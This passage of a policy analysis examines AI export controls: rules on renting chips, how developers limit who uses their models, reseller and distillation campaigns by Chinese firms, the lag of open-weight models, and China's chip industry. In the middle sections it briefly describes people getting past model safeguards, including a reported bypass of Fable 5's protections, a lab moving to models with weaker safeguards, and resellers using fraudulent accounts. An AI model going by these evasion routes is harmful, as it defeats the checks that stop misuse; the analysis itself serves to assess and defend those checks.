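The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defends the restriction as a "logical extension" of the existing ban on supplying chips to the same companies. Cantwell complains that the Commerce Department left the rental route open despite warnings. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to act.

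Losing customers will probably hurt data-centre operators more than Nvidia, which expects its backlog of orders to replace any lost sales. An operator with many tenants can rent the freed chips to others while compute is scarce. An operator that borrowed heavily to build for a single Chinese company may have to find a new tenant for the whole site, perhaps at a lower rent, or hope that BIS grants a licence before the February deadline.

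## Restrictions on access to models

A company that cannot buy or rent advanced chips can still benefit from them by using a model that runs on someone else's chips. The model's developer usually decides who may use it, and can refuse a customer without a government order.

### How developers control who uses a model

The simplest limit is geographic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that the company does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Customers can fake a location fairly easily, so developers also check identities. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, they can require users to prove their identity, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company bans accounts that fail. Developers also limit how much each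 account can use a model. These limits don't keep anyone out, but heavy users then need many accounts, which cost money and leave a pattern that the developer can look for.

A developer can also restrict what any user does with a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. If they block a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, an older model answers instead.

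The strictest method is to release a model only to vetted organisations. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, is available only to approved organisations. OpenAI similarly restricts GPT-5.5 Cyber to selected organisations, including British banks, according to ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*.

### Withdrawing a service and recalling a file

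On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the order on June 30. Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

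Anthropic complied with the order fully and almost immediately, a result no chip control has achieved. But the order, which was meant to shut out foreigners, also shut out every American customer for up to 19 days because Anthropic could not tell them apart. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order without closing the whole service.

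The order probably denied foreign users very little. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested less capable models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Even so, foreign customers had alternatives. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, one day after the order.

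Nobody could have enforced such an order against GLM-5.2, because Z.ai cannot recall the published weights and users can remove the safeguards themselves. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and notes that a cluster of a few chips can run a frontier model.

It is hard to prove that even an unpublished model has been deleted. Developers save many copies of the weights during training and spread them over many chips. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem because a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival.

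### The number of sellers and the open-weight lag

Restrictions on access to a model are easiest to maintain when few companies sell comparable models. Fairly few companies develop closed frontier models. When American security agencies listed the models that Chinese companies had tried to copy, they named Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which come from four American developers.

Four sellers can still unintentionally undermine each other's restrictions. According to Anthropic, Z.ai (known as Zhipu in China) tried to copy Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities but gave up because the safeguards degraded the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. A determined user therefore faces only the weakest safeguards on any model good enough for the job, including older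 models that are still sold.

A developer's restrictions on access to a model can matter only until open-weight models match its capabilities. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models vary with the kind of test.

| Measurement | Date | Lag behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
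| AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Mid-2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The most recent ranking, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

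The lag also depends on whether developers can see the test in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that some developers tune their models to the public tests. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's announcement that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 per cent on a cybersecurity benchmark, against 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. On that test, an open-weight model caught up with a restricted one in about two months, but the possibility of tuning is a good reason to discount the result. Epoch AI combines many tests and finds a much larger gap. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest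 closed American models.

A half-year lag is a substantial gap when abilities grow quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity task a leading model could complete on its own was doubling every 4.7 months (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At that rate, a model six to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long.

### Resold accounts

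A barred user who wants a better model than the best open one can buy access from a reseller. Anthropic describes services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, then pass on requests from customers in countries where Anthropic does not sell access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The resellers also use stolen access credentials that belong to legitimate companies, which identity checks on new accounts do not detect. OpenAI made a similar complaint about unauthorised resellers in a February 2026 letter to Congress, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

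A short calculation shows what a developer has to do to make this trade unprofitable. Let c be the cost of opening an account, r the reseller's daily profit from it, and d the chance on any day that the developer closes it. An account lasts 1/d days on average, so resale pays when

r/d > c

Suppose an account costs $20 to open and earns $5 a day. To prevent a profit, the developer has to close a quarter of these accounts every day, so that they last four days on average. If stricter identity checks raise the cost of opening an account to $100, closing 5 per cent a day is enough. A tighter usage limit also helps, by reducing what each account earns per day. At the peak of the largest campaign that Anthropic has reported, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 each. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, the same traffic would have needed about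 30,000 accounts.

Unlike officials who chase smuggled chips, developers can see forbidden traffic on their own servers and stop it without a foreign government's help. But an account is far cheaper to replace than a chip. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool, which was also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

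People who use a model through an intermediary may not know which model is answering. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. Anthropic thinks one of those customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Identity checks on the account holders would have revealed nothing about that customer.

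### Copying through distillation

Some barred companies want to copy a model's abilities as well as use them. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers, which covered periods of different lengths.

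| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba's campaign either grew quickly or was larger than Anthropic first realised. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic had reported 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, about 640,000 a day, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

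All these figures come from a company that competes with the accused and has long supported export controls against China. The American government backs the general charge. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies in September. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound". Computer Weekly notes that American developers have also faced accusations of training on other people's data without permission.

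Nobody outside these companies knows how much the copying helped. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip controls, because copying on this scale requires advanced chips and because the Chinese models' quality partly reflects American work. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) contrasts that argument with the doubts about export controls that DeepSeek's success had raised. Anthropic's argument has some merit, but if Anthropic is right about the copying, chip controls also achieve less than they appear to, because a developer short of chips can do less training of its own by copying the models of a developer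 that has enough.

By October, Anthropic's early results suggested that new safeguards had cut the data copiers obtained by 90 to 99 per cent. If the same reduction applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain, the upper end of which is close to the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. If open-weight models fell clearly further behind over the next year, that would be the best evidence that the safeguards work and that the copying had mattered.

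Vetting users seems to stop distillation better than any filter. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use.

### The falling cost of the same ability

A restriction also weakens as substitutes get cheaper. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much.

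That comparison somewhat favors the cheaper model because it covers only tasks that V4-Pro could do reliably. On AISI's simulated network, a long V4-Pro run cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5, but V4-Pro got less far. An attacker with $1,000 could afford about 840 V4-Pro runs or 12 Opus 4.5 runs. The extra attempts help only if they get past the point where V4-Pro usually stalls. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices, which may not reflect the cost of the computing.

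Falling compute requirements weaken the controls on chips too. Suppose a Chinese company needs to rent 5,000 H100s to serve a model to its customers, and the compute needed for the same service falls tenfold in a year. This year an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents 5,000 H100s to the company, because the November 2026 threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. Next year the company needs only 500, which is below the threshold if the data centre has no other Chinese customers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less, and officials have no practical way to license those cards one by one. The compute needed for training is also falling.

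### How long Project Glasswing's head start lasts

Project Glasswing is the clearest test so far of a vetted-user programme. In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), on June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications.

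The programme is useful roughly until someone outside it can get an equivalent model from any source without vetting. After that, the restriction still burdens the organisations that obey it but no longer denies attackers anything.

AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cybersecurity ability from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both in April 2026. OpenAI's customers could therefore get a model of the same general class as Mythos Preview within weeks, though only through a company that can monitor and ban them. In June, Anthropic offered the public a stronger model, Fable 5, with the dangerous abilities blocked. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Fable 5 is an unrestricted equivalent of Mythos Preview.

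When an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview arrives depends on how quickly open-weight developers can copy a sudden jump in capability. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. If open-weight developers can copy such a jump as quickly as they copy ordinary progress, they will match it six to seven months later. If they only keep following the old trend, they will take about seven months longer.

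| Assumption | Date of an open-weight equivalent | Useful life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual lag of 6–7 months | October–November 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Usual lag plus the 7-month jump | May–June 2027 | 13–14 months |

In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027. The October measurement slightly favours the later dates, because if GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind when Z.ai announced it in August, it was level with the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview. AISI warns, however, that its measured lag does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps of April.

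Anthropic has kept the restriction for later versions of the model it first applied to. In November 2026 it still offered the latest version only to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By then its ordinary models had caught up with older restricted ones. With its safeguards removed, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 per cent on one cybersecurity test, against 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic now also vets security teams that want the advanced cyber features of Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5. In effect, it is restricting an ability rather than a model, which makes sense when each new generation of ordinary models acquires that ability.

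Z.ai tried a much shorter delay with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how selected security partners tested the model during the delay, after which Z.ai published the weights under a permissive licence. Two weeks is enough time to fix a few urgent flaws, but not to update a hospital system's computers.

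### Government rules on weights and releases

Governments have done less to control models than chips, and their rules mostly do not cover open weights. The United States created a licence requirement for exporting unpublished weights in January 2025 and did not remove it until November 2026, but officials had orders not to enforce it. A companion rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security removed at the same time, extended the requirement to weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight. Enforcing these rules would not have stopped a foreign company from using or distilling a hosted model, since it could do both without the weights leaving the developer's servers.

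The June 2026 order did reach hosted models, and it came as a sudden directive to a single company. Anthropic has since offered government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, which could let officials object before customers depend on a model. A voluntary White House framework also provides for reviewing certain closed models for cybersecurity risks, but so far it does not cover open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The review therefore leaves out the models that developers cannot withdraw after release.

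### Whether a temporary restriction is worth having

The main argument for restricting access is that excessive caution is easy to reverse. A developer can open access the next day, as Anthropic did on July 1, but it cannot recall dangerous weights once it has published them. Barnett adds that nobody knows in advance which model will be too dangerous to release, and therefore recommends acting early. Developers can also see misuse of models they host. Anthropic could describe Alibaba's campaign only because the traffic passed through its servers.

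Opponents reply that restrictions burden legitimate users immediately. Anthropic's improved classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests in routine coding than before. Open-weight models have advantages that a restricted service cannot offer. AISI notes that organisations can run them privately, adapt them, and rely on a model that no supplier can change or discontinue. Each abrupt suspension makes that last advantage more attractive, so a government that issues orders like June's too often will probably push foreign customers towards Chinese models.

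Defenders need strong models too. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach, and Clem Delangue, who runs the company, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, which supports giving defenders a head start, provided they can use it.

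Defenders can so far use only part of what restricted access offers them. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding software flaws to checking, disclosing and repairing them. Repairs can also help attackers who read them before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet shipped, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cybersecurity tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 to Project Glasswing. Many of those 200 maintain software that others rely on, so their repairs can protect far more than 200 organisations, but only after those organisations install them.

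## New suppliers, substitutes and falling compute needs

Open-weight developers can match a restricted model within months. Replacing restricted chips takes much longer, because a country barred from buying them has to build factories and sometimes the machines that go into them. But the compute needed for any given AI ability keeps falling, so the country will need fewer chips to reach that ability later.

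### Synthetic rubber in the Second World War

In early 1942 Japan overran Malaya and the Dutch East Indies and cut off about 90 per cent of America's natural rubber supply. The United States had used about 775,000 tons of rubber in 1941, mostly for tyres, and its factories had made only about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber.

In September 1942 a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch worked out how much synthetic rubber the United States needed by the end of 1943. Stocks in July were 578,000 tons, and the committee expected another 53,000 tons of imports. The armed forces and other essential users needed 842,000 tons, even if civilians got no new car tyres. That left a gap of 211,000 tons.

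| Year | US synthetic rubber output (tons, approximate) |
| --- | --- |
| 1941 | 8,000 |
| 1942 | 22,000 |
| 1943 | 230,000 |
| 1944 | Over 750,000 |

American synthetic rubber output closed the gap in 1943 with little to spare, and a year later it almost equalled the country's total pre-war rubber consumption. The government spent about $700 million on plants and had oil, chemical and rubber companies run them. Their engineers already had a recipe, because German chemists had developed the main type of synthetic rubber around 1930 and Standard Oil of New Jersey had acquired rights to it. The ingredients came from American oil and grain. Officials also rationed tyres, and then petrol, mainly to reduce demand for rubber.

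No foreign power could stop American firms from building the equipment they needed. A country cut off from AI chips has a harder time making its own, because the governments that withhold the chips also withhold many of the machines that make them.

Natural rubber returned after 1945, but the new synthetic rubber industry kept a large part of the American market. A supplier that loses a market to a ban may therefore not recover it when the ban ends.

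### China's rare-earth restrictions of 2010 and 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets and other products. In 2010 China mined about 97 per cent of the world's supply. That July it cut the year's export quota to about 30,000 tonnes, 40 per cent less than in 2009. In September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese patrol boats near disputed islands, and shipments to Japan largely stopped for about two months, although China never announced a ban.

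Japan released the trawler's captain within days of the first reports of the stoppage, so it may have had some political effect. Its economic effect soon faded. Prices of several rare earths rose about tenfold by mid-2011, then fell most of the way back by the end of 2012. Manufacturers used less of them, an Australian company opened a mine and a refinery with Japanese finance, and the American company Molycorp reopened a mine in California. Some exports also evaded the quota. In a 2012 white paper, the Chinese government said that foreign customs offices had recorded 35 to 59 per cent more Chinese rare earths arriving in 2006–2008 than its own customs had recorded leaving. The quota did not cover finished magnets, so foreign companies could keep buying those from China.

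In April 2025 China answered new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports had fallen by about three-quarters from a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week. In June the US government agreed to lift several of its own export restrictions, including one on chip design software, in return for China issuing licences faster.

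By then China's share of mining had fallen to roughly 70 per cent, but it still had about 90 per cent of refining and magnets. Based on market share alone, the 2025 restriction should have been the weaker one. At an elasticity of 3, the formula for a buyer that loses its main supplier gives a sixfold rise in cost if that supplier had 97 per cent of the market and a threefold rise if it had 90 per cent.

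The 2025 licences also differed in covering the stage of production that was hardest to replace, since almost nobody outside China could separate the heavier rare earths in quantity. Applicants now had to say who would use the goods, which made resale riskier. Beijing had spent the intervening years closing illegal mines and merging the industry into a few state-controlled groups, so it had far fewer sellers to watch. This time it also offered relief in exchange for concessions, which gave the American government something to gain by giving way.

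Foreign buyers of rare earths had 15 years' warning, but they diversified mining much more than refining. Low prices were one reason refining lagged. Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, after the crisis had passed and cheap Chinese supply had returned. When the Pentagon agreed in July 2025 to invest $400 million in Molycorp's former mine in California, it also guaranteed the new owner a minimum price for ten years. A dominant supplier that relaxes its restrictions early enough can ruin new competitors unless their governments protect them.

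### How many AI chips China makes

Chinese chip designers have gained customers quickly. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). In the first half of 2026 it had 34 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (The Standard, 2026). Huawei had 28 per cent, and four other Chinese designers together had 19 per cent.

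Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in China in those six months, about 530,000 fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, an increase of up to 270,000. Total shipments still rose by about 5 per cent, so smaller suppliers more than made up the remaining shortfall. These figures don't account for differences in chip speed, and IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had included.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* measures computing power instead and includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

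| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

By this estimate, Chinese-designed chips provide half the compute inside China and a third of all the compute Chinese companies can use. A second ChinaTalk article reached about the same total by working backwards from the compute that Chinese models need. The figure for rented chips is the least certain, and the November 2026 rule on remote access could reduce how much compute Chinese companies rent.

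Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed compute, but its past sales are a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that Taiwan's TSMC made more than 2 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for Huawei's shell companies after the controls began. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which have one die each, and 650,000 of the 910C, which have two. Those chips contain 1.9 million dies, and TSMC could have made nearly all of them. But SMIC, China's largest foundry, also made Ascend dies, and some of TSMC's may still have been in storage.

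Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, including chips built with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

### Memory, foundries and lithography

High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest constraint on China's AI chip supply. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company could make it in volume by November 2026. Huawei designs its own but does not disclose who manufactures it. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, planned in October to begin limited production of a type called HBM3E. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* puts its yield, the share of chips that work, at 20 to 30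 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. At a yield of 25 per cent, CXMT has to make 2.8 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones. One person told Reuters that CXMT's samples performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

CXMT's decision to start anyway shows how badly Chinese chip designers need the memory. They have been paying several times the normal price for foreign memory through unofficial channels. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60 per cent and blamed a shortage of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

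Chinese foundries are less of a bottleneck for Huawei than for its smaller competitors. SMIC is the only one that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class logic chips, a generation that TSMC reached in 2018. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yields for this class below 50 per cent in 2025, compared with TSMC's 90 per cent. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and that making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers a month. But Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, treat this capacity as the most immediate limit on replacing Nvidia, and SMIC itself expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027. Both assessments could be right if SMIC supplies Huawei before its smaller competitors.

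Foreign lithography machines will probably take China longest to replace. SMIC makes its best chips by exposing the same layer several times with deep ultraviolet machines, an older type than extreme ultraviolet machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai planned to build about five deep ultraviolet machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. They need further testing and are far from matching ASML's, but they would help China if foreign governments stopped ASML from selling or servicing its older machines there. China still provided about 16 per cent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

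China has also built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that is years from production. In October 2026, a Chinese start-up showed a 15-watt light source for such machines. Early versions of an ASML machine had 125 to 150 watts, and even that was far too little for mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The start-up expects to need three to five more years.

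Huawei tries to compensate for its slower chips by connecting more of them. It says customers have installed over 1,000 systems that link large numbers of its 910C chips (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. But DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still do most of their training on Nvidia chips, partly because developers find Huawei's software unstable and poorly documented.

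Huawei's published plans would slowly narrow the gap between its individual chips and Nvidia's. Huawei promises a new generation each year with roughly double the computing power of the last. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that Nvidia's best data-centre chips have doubled in speed every 1.43 years on one common measure. If both rates held, Huawei would need about five years to close the threefold gap that Blablová and Rahman measured in 2025. Epoch AI, however, expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind through 2030, because Nvidia can use the same design improvements on denser silicon.

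### Whether the controls built the rival

Jensen Huang of Nvidia says that American policy forced the company to cede a $50 billion market to Huawei. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but some evidence supports the claim. SMIC used only 68 per cent of its capacity in early 2023 and was still cutting some prices in early 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it was using 93.7 per cent and raising prices. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) attributes this mainly to export controls, since Chinese designers of AI chips can no longer use TSMC. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

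The controls may also have led Chinese developers to build models that need fewer chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably prompted many of the efficiency improvements in Chinese open-weight models. It describes the link between the controls and faster Chinese chip production as a correlation, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

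The opposing view is that China would have built this industry anyway. A 2017 government plan named hardware as a weak point in China's AI ambitions, and large subsidies followed. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the first American rule on AI chips, although the United States had put Huawei under sanctions that May. The Chinese government now makes companies seek approval to import even the Nvidia chips that the United States allows, and it wants 70 per cent of silicon wafers to come from domestic suppliers in 2026. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) quotes industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an interest in convincing the United States that controls are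 pointless. But if the observers are right, selling more Nvidia chips would not win back the Chinese market either.

Supporters of the controls also point to how few chips China can make. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This is plausible, since those chips would have about as much computing power as three million H100s, more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese-designed chips so far. The article also says that Huawei would have less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased its own a hundredfold by 2027. That looks too strong, because if Huawei makes 2 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, a hundredfold increase would bring it to twice Nvidia's 2026 output.

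Much of this disagreement comes from treating different controls as one policy. The ban on selling finished chips increased demand for Chinese ones, while the bans on selling lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limited how many chips Chinese companies could make. Huawei's 60 per cent price rise reflects both effects, because a company can raise prices that much only when customers want more than it can produce.

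While that shortage lasts, more Nvidia chips in China would probably lower Huawei's prices much more than its output. Lower prices would leave Huawei less money to invest, as they did Molycorp, but Beijing can protect Huawei by blocking imports or paying subsidies. The chip ban has therefore probably sped up the Chinese industry somewhat, while the equipment and memory bans have slowed it by more. Nobody can measure either effect well, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without controls. SMIC's recovery is also weaker evidence than it looks, since its co-chief executive said most of the new demand was for supporting parts, such as power-management chips, rather than processors.

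### How falling compute needs close a gap

A barred developer can also catch up with a given model without getting more chips, as researchers find better model designs, training methods and ways to choose data. This algorithmic progress lets a new model match an older one's ability with less compute. Researchers measure it by comparing how much compute older and newer models used to reach the same score. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

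Part of that spread probably comes from differences in what the estimates include, such as improvements made after the main training run. A developer with little compute may gain less than average if some methods help only in very large runs.

Let G be the compute gap, meaning how many times more compute a model requires today than the barred developer has. Let a be the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years the requirement has fallen by a factor of aᵗ, so the developer can train the model once aᵗ = G. Taking logarithms gives

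t = ln(G)/ln(a)

| Compute gap G | Years if a = 3 | Years if a = 10 | Years if a = 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.54 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 23.6 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the speed of Nvidia's restricted chips with that of chips exporters could sell freely. They found that relaxing the American rules could shrink the gap from 23.6 to 3.54. A Chinese developer with as many chips as its American rival would face about the same gap. At a = 3, the relaxation would save the developer about 1.7 years.

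The last row is an extreme case. Barnett says training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and warns that controls on compute would stop working if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model. If compute needs kept falling at a constant rate, a training run that now takes 100,000 chips would need only one of them in about 3 to 10 years. Nobody knows whether progress could continue that far.

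All these times are for reaching a fixed capability, the one that leading models have today. They are not times for catching up with the frontier, which moves on in the meantime. Suppose both developers use the same algorithms and both increase their compute by a factor of g each year. The gap between them then never closes, and the barred developer stays behind by

ln(G)/ln(ag)

With G = 30, a = 3 and g = 2, it is always about 1.9 years behind. That lag could be enough for a government that wants to stay ahead of a military rival, but it would not be enough for one that wants to permanently deny a rival a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon.

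The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail closed ones by only about half a year. With the same a and g, that lag would imply a compute gap of a factor of about 2.4. The real gap between leading American and Chinese developers is probably larger, so either compute needs are falling faster than threefold a year or distillation is making up some of the difference.

### Training across scattered sites

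Limits on cluster size depend on developers needing many chips in one place. During ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Nvidia's links carry up to 900 gigabytes a second for each chip, thousands of times more than a typical office internet line.

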